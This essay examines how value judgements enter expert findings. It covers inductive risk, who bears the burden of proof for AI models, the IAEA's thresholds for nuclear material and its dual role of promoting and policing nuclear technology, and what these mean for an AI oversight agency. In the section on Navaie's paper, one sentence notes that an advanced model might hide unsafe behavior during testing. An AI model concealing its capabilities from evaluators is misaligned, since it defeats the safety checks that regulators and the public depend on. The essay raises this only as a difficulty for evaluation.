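Scientists then had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. The lowest dose produced no significant increase in tumors, but with only 50 female rats in each group, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. A minister who received only a final probability would not know about the vote or the assumption. Under Jeffrey's proposal, experts would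 therefore still make these earlier decisions, though not the final one.

### Shared scientific standards

Isaac Levi, replying to Rudner in 1960, agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that they need to weigh the practical consequences of error when they do. He distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. In his view, people who become scientists commit themselves to standards of evidence that serve the search for truth. A chemist can then accept a result by those standards and leave others to decide whether it is safe to act on.

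The philosopher Audi explains that if scientific method itself requires moral judgements, people can no longer appeal to it as a neutral way of deciding between certain competing moral views. Governments that disagree about AI would want to appeal to an agency in just that way.

Levi's position works well for research whose errors harm nobody outside the field. Douglas largely concedes this, and gives the behavior of atom beams as an example. It works less well for an inspectorate, whose findings are meant for governments to act on. Standards that look purely scientific may also favor one kind of error. Douglas cites Carl Cranor, who argued that the usual standards for testing toxic substances miss too many real dangers, and that these misses harm society more than false alarms do.

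A fixed standard would still help keep an agency impartial, because its staff would not have to weigh the consequences of error in each case. But whoever chose the standard would already have weighed them.

### Saying less

Betz accepts that a scientist who gives a plain yes or no under uncertainty must make a value judgement, but he denies that scientific advisers have to answer that way. With the dioxin slides, they could report a range of tumor counts, work out the results with and without assuming a safe dose, and show what happens at several levels of significance. They could also make conditional statements, such as "if you accept this error rate, then dioxin causes cancer at this dose."

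Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his model. Its guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what authors can say in each. Betz wants advisers to keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. Douglas had argued that a scientist must still decide whether an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that some hedged statements are so weak that nobody has a practical reason to doubt them.

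He is right about that, but an agency that makes only such safe statements might be much less useful. "We cannot rule out that this model would help someone build a weapon" may be beyond reasonable doubt for dozens of models, so a government could not use it to tell them apart. Betz thinks that mere possibilities can be relevant to policy, for example in planning for the worst case. State B, however, needs to know whether the probability is above 50%. To help State B, the agency has to be more informative and accept a larger chance of error. Even under the climate panel's guidance, authors have to decide which of the six states they are in, which means deciding how much disagreement among experts rules out a firmer statement.

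Both sides of the debate over value-free science concede something to the other. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but concludes that scientists who advise governments still make value judgements, for deep-seated pragmatic reasons. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that some versions of the argument fail, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Stamenkovic (2023) defends the legacy of the value-free ideal, yet asks scientists to minimize the influence of outside values on accepting and rejecting claims, rather than to exclude it.

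Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes a compromise in which advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and then prepare several policy packages that serve different goals. An AI agency could report p = 20% and add that this justifies action for anyone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. This would make the value judgement explicit and let each government supply its own.

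An agency that claimed to make no value judgements would also be easier to attack. According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), a reasonable technical case can almost always be made for a different method, more data or another explanation, and interested parties with enough money can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make it. A company that disliked a finding could then embarrass the agency by exposing a single value judgement behind it.

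### The burden of proof for AI models

Recent work on AI evaluation has the same problem, sometimes as a dispute about who has to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti's position with that of Miotti and Wasil. Righetti holds that a model that cannot pass a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. He recommends tests that would leave policymakers and the public in no doubt that an intervention, such as pausing development, was justified. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do.

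If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, nobody can prove that it is dangerous or that it is safe. The developer can go ahead if regulators have to prove danger, but must wait if it has to prove safety itself. Whoever assigns the burden of proof has therefore decided whether it is worse to allow a dangerous model or to delay a safe one.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims should need stronger evidence as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse, and that even a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe. Under the rule above, a 0.1% risk justifies a declaration of danger if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say that missing a risk of human extinction is at least that bad. A government that feared losing a military lead because of a false alarm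 might choose a lower ratio. Navaie's principle is reasonable, but it rests on the kind of moral judgement that Rudner described.

His paper also shows why Jeffrey's advice is harder to follow for AI than for vaccines. Aviation regulators can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie thinks AI safety lacks the accident records and well-defined failures that would make such a number meaningful. No finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do, and an advanced model might hide unsafe behavior during testing. Experts could easily disagree about whether p was 2% or 40%. Outside checks might narrow the gap, but Navaie found no independent verification of the central claim in any of ten alignment papers. His study was a small pilot, and he coded the papers alone.

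*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explicitly applies the concept of inductive risk to conclusions drawn from machine-learning scores. Its example is a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss out on more effective and consistent policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste public money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. The paper concludes that weighing these risks involves value judgements, but still considers it reasonable to treat the poor scores as a warning against relying on such algorithms. An agency that treats a low score as proof that a model lacks a dangerous skill runs a similar risk, and any capability threshold it adopts fixes in advance the balance between missed dangers and false alarms.

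### Words that describe and judge at once

Values can also enter a finding through its wording, and more evidence doesn't prevent this. Suppose perfect tests showed that a model raised the share of untrained people who could complete a hazardous laboratory procedure from 10% to 15%. People could accept those numbers and still disagree about whether to call the model dangerous.

"Dangerous" describes what something can do and also judges that this is bad enough to worry about. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies the science of well-being, calls empirical claims "mixed claims" when defining at least one of their variables presupposes a value judgement. "This model is dangerous" and "this nuclear program is peaceful" are much like mixed claims. A reactor that powers a navy's submarine is not a bomb, but many people would hesitate to call it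 peaceful. The philosopher Brown includes the normative weight of scientific concepts among the standard arguments against the value-free ideal, and Betz says that his defense of the ideal does not address this argument.

An agency could try to give a word like "substantial" a technical definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a "substantial" increase in risk as one that is greater than detectable. This is less neutral than it sounds, because what testers can detect depends on how many people they test. With the same model, an increase from 10% to 15% might be undetectable in a small trial and obvious in a large one. Politicians will probably also read "substantial" in its ordinary sense, as large enough to matter.

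The agency would be safer reporting the two percentages and letting governments choose the adjective. But when a treaty or law already contains a word like "peaceful" or "dangerous", someone has to decide which facts meet that description.

### Choosing a standard and faking a result

Even if an agency can't avoid value judgements, that doesn't justify reporting whatever its funders want to hear. Values can influence its work in three ways, and only one of them is misconduct.

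- **Choosing a question.** Defenders of the value-free ideal generally accept that values decide which harms an agency tests for, because the choice comes before the inquiry, and the test results can still be accurate.
- **Choosing an error rate.** Here values determine how much evidence the agency demands. Douglas calls this an indirect role, because the evidence still determines whether a particular model meets the standard.
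- **Falsifying a result.** An official who changes a score to protect a company has put a preference in the place of evidence. Douglas, following Hempel, insists that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument.

Choosing an acceptable error rate can become dishonest if an agency does it after seeing the results. If an agency normally declares a model dangerous when it estimates a 20% chance of danger, but raises that threshold to 50% after seeing the results for a favored company's model, it has faked the verdict without altering any data. Outsiders could catch this only if the agency had published its threshold before the tests began.

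## How did the IAEA turn "enough for a bomb" into a number?

The IAEA sets its main threshold, the significant quantity, before any inspection. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives a significant quantity for each kind of nuclear material. A bomb can use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium, which needs no further enrichment. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235.

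The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a material into finished metal weapon parts. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary added timeliness goals, which set the longest time the agency should take to detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
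| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

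The 2022 edition keeps the quantities and the conversion times. Its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists fixed timeliness goals, and treats detection time as a parameter for planning how often to inspect.

The old detection goals already allowed more time than the agency's own estimates of conversion time. According to the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, yet a state with plutonium metal could have finished its weapon parts about three weeks before the goal required detection. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found this puzzling and thought both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state.

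### Who chose the figures

The agency traced its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to a 1967 United Nations document. Its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, then spent several years putting numbers on terms in the standard safeguards agreement, such as "significant quantities" and "timely detection". In 1977 the panel proposed values for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. Cochran stresses that the panel offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the agency accepted them as such. The uranium figures of 25 and 75 kilograms appeared in the agency's first glossary in 1980 and have not changed since.

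The quantities are meant to represent what a state with no nuclear weapons would need to make its first. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, and officials usually quoted five or six kilograms as the minimum for a simple design. The IAEA added an allowance for material lost in manufacture and set its figure at eight kilograms. The allowance makes inspections less demanding, because a state can divert more before it reaches the threshold.

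For conversion times, the IAEA makes the stricter assumption that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested its processes with substitute materials and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. A state with no weapons program would need far longer. The agency is therefore lenient about the amount of material and strict about the time, and physics doesn't require either choice.

### The case for one kilogram

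In August 1994 Cochran and Paine, two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its figures to about an eighth. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), they proposed one kilogram of plutonium and three kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They calculated that the Nagasaki design with only three kilograms of plutonium would still explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of high explosive. The United States had tested bombs of about that force in 1951 with one to two kilograms.

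The IAEA had set such designs aside as special cases that needed the highly sophisticated techniques of nuclear-weapon states. Cochran and Paine replied that much of this knowledge had since become public, and that safeguards also cover technologically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany. They also thought allowing for manufacturing losses was unwise, since a state could recover much of the lost material.

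Other weapons experts disagreed about the right figure. The physicist Richard Garwin told the *New York Times* that it should be lowered to four kilograms of plutonium or less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1950 to 1970, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He accepted that expert designers could build a bomb with less than eight kilograms, but doubted that terrorists could.

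Experiments on plutonium can't settle Mark's objection, which was about whose skill to assume. American agencies have made their own assumptions. The Department of Energy uses four kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses eight. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) attributes the difference to their assumptions about the adversary. At the time of the NRDC report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security rules to companies holding as little as two kilograms.

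The amount needed also depends on how large an explosion has to be to count. The IAEA's definition refers to a nuclear explosive device without giving a minimum force, while the NRDC treated the force of 1,000 tons of explosive as enough. Counting only bombs as powerful as Nagasaki's gives a higher figure from the same physics. The choice can change how large a stockpile looks to the public. By the NRDC's figure for uranium, Iran's 265 kilograms of uranium-235 would have been about 88 significant quantities.

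### Why the agency kept eight kilograms

IAEA spokesman David Kyd largely conceded the technical point, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that they set the benchmarks. He estimated that accounting for smaller losses could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections. It then had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries.

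Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, replied formally in September 1994. He wrote that the agency had reviewed its figures repeatedly, taking into account the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the costs of safeguards, and had never found sufficient reason to change them. The amount described as enough for a bomb therefore depended partly on the cost of safeguards.

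Lower figures make inspections more expensive because inspectors have to visit often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and he thinks this makes any change politically charged in an agency that is chronically short of money.

Cochran and Paine use a simplified example to show how a lower threshold would affect an inspected plant. A small factory makes plutonium fuel, and every year about 15 kilograms of plutonium stay behind in its machinery. The operator can measure this residue only to within about 10%, so after five years the uncertainty is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 kilograms, close to the IAEA's threshold. With a threshold of one kilogram, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

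Operators resisted. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that new instruments for measuring smaller amounts would be ruinously expensive. She accused the NRDC of trying to shut down the industry that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Cochran did say that the world would be better off without commerce in weapons-usable materials, but his opinion of the industry doesn't determine whether his calculation is right.

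The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas (NPPP 2014) observed that experts had discussed improvements to safeguards for decades. It blamed the failure to adopt them on industry opposition to intrusive inspections, governments' concern for their sovereignty, and cost. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even the existing goals required.

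An inspectorate can reasonably consider cost, since spending its whole budget looking for single kilograms at a few plants might lead it to neglect more serious risks elsewhere. But the agency could publish both the least material a capable state would need for a bomb and the smallest loss the agency can afford to look for. Governments could then see how much risk they had accepted to save money.

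### How much can go missing unnoticed?

Even with the threshold at eight kilograms, inspectors at the largest plants cannot detect a loss that small by accounting alone. The agency compares the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount that measurements find there. It calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock**

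At an ordinary reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to separate the plutonium, so its operators have to measure liquids and powders. Errors in those measurements make MUF differ from zero even when nobody has taken anything.

Suppose that these errors follow the familiar bell curve with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). The agency must choose an alarm level. If it wants false alarms in only 5% of the years when nothing is missing, it sets the level at 1.645σ. A loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors would push MUF below the level as often as above it. To catch a loss 95% of the time, the loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ:

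**Smallest loss reliably detected = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ**

Suppose a hypothetical plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error. Sigma is 80 kilograms, so the smallest loss it can reliably detect is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. If someone took a single significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

This example is illustrative, but its inputs are realistic. Large commercial plants can process about 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which is about 1% plutonium. The IAEA's glossary lists 1% as the expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, a value set in the 1970s from operating experience. Halving a plant's measurement error would halve the result to 132 kilograms.

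The result also depends on the error rates. The 2001 glossary listed 90% as a "high" probability of detection and 20% as a "low" one for planning how many items to sample. It usually set the false-alarm rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. Applied to the same hypothetical plant, these rates produce very different answers:

| False alarms | Detection | Smallest loss detected at that rate | Significant quantities |
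|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 264 kg | 33 |
| 1% | 95% | 318 kg | 40 |
| 5% | 90% | 234 kg | 29 |
| 5% | 20% | 64 kg | 8 |

The measurement error depends on the plant and its instruments, and a plant can reduce it by spending money. Setting the rates requires a judgment about inductive risk, meaning how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plants handling plutonium in bulk, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Cochran estimated in 2005 that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection. In the hypothetical plant, a state that took eight kilograms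 every month would remove 96 kilograms in a year, and the annual accounts would have about a one in three chance of raising an alarm.

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by checking the accounts more often. If the measurement error shrank in proportion to the plutonium handled, a monthly check could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms within that month. But with twelve checks a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant with no missing plutonium would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The operator would also have to take inventory every month. More frequent checks also don't remove systematic errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly low.

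The agency supplements accounting with seals and cameras, which reveal whether anyone has opened a container or moved material, and it checks that a plant's layout matches the declared design. Since the mid-1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces at enrichment plants and analyzed the dust. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, thought this had dramatically improved the agency's ability to catch a plant secretly making highly enriched uranium. The method helps less at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium dust is expected.

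Because of these measures, the 264 kilograms overstates what a state could actually steal. They also make the true figure harder to calculate, because the chance that a camera will catch a diversion is harder to estimate than a weighing error. Cochran and Paine warned that seals and cameras do not assure detection when a plant's own operators plan a diversion carefully. Pellaud answered that detection is a matter of degree and that there is some chance of catching a diversion of any size. He was right, but for a small diversion from a large plant, most of that chance has to come from measures other than the accounts.

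### When does uranium become nuclear?

Before the IAEA can weigh nuclear material, someone has to decide what counts as nuclear. In *Being Nuclear* (2012), a book on uranium mining in Africa, the historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that this status, which she calls "nuclearity", depends on politics and history as well as physics, so the same thing can count as nuclear in one place or period and not in another. Her main example is uranium ore.

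The rules in the IAEA's glossary support her. The Statute lists natural uranium as "source material", a category under safeguards, but the standard agreement for NPT members excludes ore from it. Safeguards therefore do not apply to mining or ore processing. Once a mill has turned the ore into yellowcake, a concentrate, the uranium counts as source material, but the full inspection procedures still don't apply. The state mainly has to report imports, and exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Full procedures begin only when the uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

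Natural uranium is less worrying because a significant quantity of it weighs 10 tonnes and needs a lot of processing before it can go into a bomb. But physics doesn't determine whether inspections should begin at the mine, the mill or the purification plant, since the uranium atoms are the same at all three. Starting later spares mining companies and their governments the inspections, but it leaves the agency knowing less about where uranium comes from.

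Governments later moved part of this line. Under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, states must supply information about their uranium mines and concentration plants. The Board of Governors can also add materials to the Statute's lists. Although fissionability is a physical property, under the standard agreement an addition binds a state only if that state accepts it.

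The Board faced a similar choice in 1999 over neptunium and americium, two elements in used reactor fuel. Both have fissionable isotopes, and according to the glossary, americium may be usable in a nuclear explosive. The Board judged that neptunium posed considerably less risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. It left both outside the official definition of nuclear material and arranged for states to report on them voluntarily. That may well have been sensible, but it depended on the Board's judgment of what states were likely to do with the two elements.

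### One number for every state

Agreed figures can still help keep an agency impartial. The IAEA's traditional inspection rules assume that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, regardless of what is known about it. Officials under pressure to protect an ally would have to change the figure for everyone or break a published rule. The agency now tailors its inspections to individual states, but it has promised uniform processes and "consistent and non-discriminatory" treatment of all states with the same type of agreement (IAEA, 2014).

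States may also find it easier to keep an imperfect figure than to agree on a new one, because each would know which proposals would bring more inspectors to its own plants. The same could be true of a threshold for the computing power used to train an AI model.

The agency applies the same eight-kilogram figure to every state, but it can be much more confident about some states than others. Inspectors can count every fuel assembly in a state with one ordinary reactor, while at a large reprocessing plant the annual measurement uncertainty may amount to several bombs' worth of material. The common figure also need not be eight kilograms. Cochran and Paine argued for one kilogram, reasoning that a rule covering every country has to be strict enough for the most capable.

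## Does promoting a technology compromise the agency that polices it?

Stricter thresholds would have raised costs for an industry that the IAEA is also supposed to help. Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency both to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. Article III forbids the agency to make that help subject to political, economic or military conditions incompatible with the Statute.

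Critics think an agency that both promotes and polices a technology will go easy on it. They also worry that the IAEA's help with nuclear technology might bring some countries closer to a bomb. Defenders answer that many governments would never have accepted inspectors without that help.

### The bargain and its price

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, an arrangement the IAEA Bulletin (2005) called a system of "rewards and benefits". The IAEA provides much of its share of this access through its technical cooperation program, which gives members training, equipment and expert advice. Hibbs considers this program the main reason most members belong to the agency.

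Members pay for the program through a Technical Cooperation Fund. They agreed to raise the fund along with the safeguards budget, a deal some participants saw as a cynical compromise. The two were only loosely linked, and the fund went from about four times the size of the safeguards budget in 1970 to about half of it in 1994. By Hibbs's figures, safeguards spending rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million over that period, while the fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million.

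The table shows planned spending for 2026 in millions of euros, from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). It leaves out €6 million of regular capital spending. The last column shows money the agency still hopes to raise from donors.

| Program | Regular budget | Technical cooperation | Still to be raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 171.4 | 0 | 51.3 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 34.1 | 62.0 |
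| Nuclear power, fuel and science | 47.7 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| Nuclear techniques for health, food and the environment | 48.5 | 75.0 | 28.6 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 0.7 | 18.6 |

Safeguards take 39% of the regular budget. The third, fourth and fifth rows, which are mostly promotion, take 29%. With technical cooperation money included, promotion receives more than safeguards, about €222 million compared with €171 million. But most of the promotion has little to do with reactors. Within technical cooperation, human health projects receive €35.2 million and nuclear power €6.9 million. Helping a country's hospital treat cancer gives the agency's inspectors little reason to be lenient with that country.

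IAEA members disagree about whether promotion or safeguards should come first. The G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), issued by a bloc of developing countries, calls promotional activities the agency's "main statutory functions" and complains that approved aid projects worth about €59 million had no funding. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) also supports technical cooperation, but stresses that safeguards are legal obligations and will probably need more money. Members froze the regular budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, which cuts funding for both in real terms.

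### Can peaceful help lead to a bomb?

The IAEA grew out of Atoms for Peace, an American program that spread reactors and training around the world. The political scientist Jacques Hymans quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman's charge that the program "tore a gaping hole into the dikes" against proliferation.

Matthew Fuhrmann tested the charge statistically in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Using some 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from the second half of the twentieth century, he compared countries year by year, controlling for other likely causes such as wealth and military rivalry. Countries that had received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program, especially if they faced a security threat. He argues that civilian help makes a bomb easier to build by providing trained people and materials, so leaders are more tempted when a threat appears.

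IAEA aid could have a different effect from bilateral deals because it comes with the agency's own conditions on peaceful use. Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied IAEA aid separately in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*. They found a statistically and substantively significant link between technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, and decisions to seek nuclear weapons from 1972 on. The finding does not cover aid for cancer treatment or pest control.

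Causation could run the other way in both studies, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for fuel-cycle training. Researchers cannot observe when it first wanted one. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The agreements he studied are also an imperfect measure of help, since countries can sign one and then deliver very little. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig blamed proliferation on a narrower category, sensitive assistance such as help building enrichment or reprocessing plants.

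Weapons programs are also rare. Suppose that two countries in a thousand start one in a given year, and that help triples the rate to six. The relative effect is large, but 994 countries still do not start one. With so few cases, recoding two or three countries could noticeably change the result. Even a small absolute effect can matter a lot, though, because each case may end in a nuclear-armed state.

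In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller disputes the overall conclusion. He accepts that an energy program makes a state more technically capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Hymans goes further in his study of Yugoslavia under Tito, arguing that foreign cooperation drew scientists away and weakened the country's weapons effort.

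These findings can be reconciled because Miller studies energy programs, which depend on foreign fuel and attract attention, while Brown and Kaplow's result concerns help with the fuel cycle. An agency could therefore promote most nuclear technology with little risk if it were strict about fuel-cycle projects.

The IAEA has sometimes been strict about the aid it gives. In 1979 its Board began requiring states to sign agreements that their aid projects were peaceful, and a few gave up future aid rather than sign. In 2006 the agency refused Iran safety-related help for a research reactor at Arak because of proliferation concerns. An agency that simply wanted to spread nuclear technology would have agreed to help. But the refusal also withheld safety advice from a reactor that Iran meant to build anyway.

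### Chernobyl and the World Health Organization

Most of the argument about conflict of interest has concerned health. Critics often cite a 1959 agreement between the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO). It recognizes the IAEA's primary responsibility for research on peaceful atomic energy, while preserving the WHO's right to work on every aspect of health. If either plans a program in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

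Campaigners read that clause as giving the IAEA, which promotes nuclear technology, a veto. One group, IndependentWHO, kept a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva from 2007 to 2017. The WHO replies that the duty to consult is mutual, that it has similar agreements with other UN bodies, and that this one doesn't stop it from doing its own research.

The early dispute about thyroid cancer after Chernobyl supports both sides. In 1991 an IAEA-led project reported that it had found no health disorders in the contaminated areas that it could attribute directly to radiation, though it warned that thyroid tumors might increase later. The next year, Belarusian doctors reported in *Nature* that childhood thyroid cancer had already risen sharply. In the same issue, WHO official Keith Baverstock and his colleagues, who had examined the cases, supported the finding. The IAEA's project had been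 too reassuring about the health effects so far, but the agency's 1959 agreement with the WHO had not prevented a WHO scientist from correcting it.

The dispute over deaths is harder to settle. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group that included the IAEA, the WHO and the three most affected countries, estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. A WHO expert group later added several million people in less contaminated areas and estimated about 9,000 deaths. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) included all of Europe and projected about 16,000 cancer deaths by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.

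Much of the difference comes from who is counted. Including people with tiny doses raises the total only if tiny doses cause some cancers, and no study of Chernobyl could detect so few extra cancers among millions of ordinary ones. Low doses of dioxin pose the same problem. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later declined to project deaths among people with low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable.

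A joint press release in 2005, titled "Chernobyl: The True Scale of the Accident", led with the figure of 4,000 deaths. The Chernobyl Forum could defend that figure for the group it covered, but the title implied that it described the whole accident. Readers who knew that the IAEA, one of the sponsors, promotes nuclear power could reasonably wonder why the release led with the figure for the smallest group. That doesn't prove that anyone at the IAEA shaped the science, but the agency's promotional role made even an honest choice look suspicious. A body with no stake in nuclear power would have had less trouble persuading people.

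### Why Washington split its own commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had the same two jobs, promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of weak rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

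After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator despite the split. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission and kept its habits. Congress returned to the question in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, when it told the regulator to revise its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

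Still, the reform gave each job to people who could defend it openly, and nobody had to balance the two in private. Congress gave up little by separating the jobs because it had power over the plants. An American utility must accept inspectors whether or not the government helps it build reactors. The IAEA needs each state's agreement first, so defenders of its double role do not think the American example applies.

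### What would an inspection-only agency lose?

If the IAEA stopped promoting nuclear technology, it would lose less legal access than defenders of its promotional role sometimes suggest. A state's duty under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to accept inspections does not depend on receiving aid. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and lost the agency's technical cooperation, but its safeguards agreement remained binding as long as it stayed in the NPT. North Korea did obstruct inspections after leaving, but it had already been doing so before.

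The larger loss would be in voluntary steps by states, such as joining the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In a 2018 speech published by New Paradigms Forum, the American official Christopher Ford described nuclear cooperation as dependent on the nonproliferation regime, so a state that values this cooperation has a reason to support inspections.

Getmansky, in *Who Gets What from IOs?*, looked for this exchange in aid data from 2004 to 2012. Countries that accepted tougher inspections or held a seat on the Board became more likely to receive technical cooperation, and in some cases received more of it. Both effects appeared only among countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States, the fund's largest donor. The pattern fits a theory that donors use aid to win cooperation from governments that would otherwise withhold it.

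This is good evidence that promotion helps win consent, but it should also worry defenders. Rewarding a state for accepting inspectors serves the agency's purpose, but rewarding it for having a vote on the Board looks more like buying its vote, and the agency's Statute forbids political conditions. The data record only who received aid, so they cannot show which of these happened. States might also receive more aid after joining the Board because they apply for more projects.

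An inspection-only agency would also learn less. A state applying for IAEA aid has to submit a work plan, describe its safety arrangements and explain why nuclear technology is the best way to reach its goal. Contact with the agency can even discourage a project. In 2006, Hibbs attended an IAEA seminar for countries new to nuclear power. Before it began, the head of an East African delegation told him that his country aimed to have a plant in ten years. After four days, he said it would need thirty years.

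Governments could keep most of these advantages by leaving the bargain in the treaty and giving the two jobs to separate bodies. The inspectors would certify that a state had met its obligations, and another organization would deliver the aid. The main obstacle is trust. The IAEA got its own aid fund because members feared that the UN's development program would give most of the money to richer and more powerful states. Developing countries would need assurance that the aid body would keep its funding once the inspectors had access.

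### Sharing AI in return for control

Law and Ho (2023) asked in *Can a dual mandate be a model* whether the IAEA's combination of promotion and control could work for AI. Several proposals pair the two. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that join them, and keep the most advanced chips from those that refuse. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues considered a body that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, but warned that wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would likewise reward states that accept monitoring.

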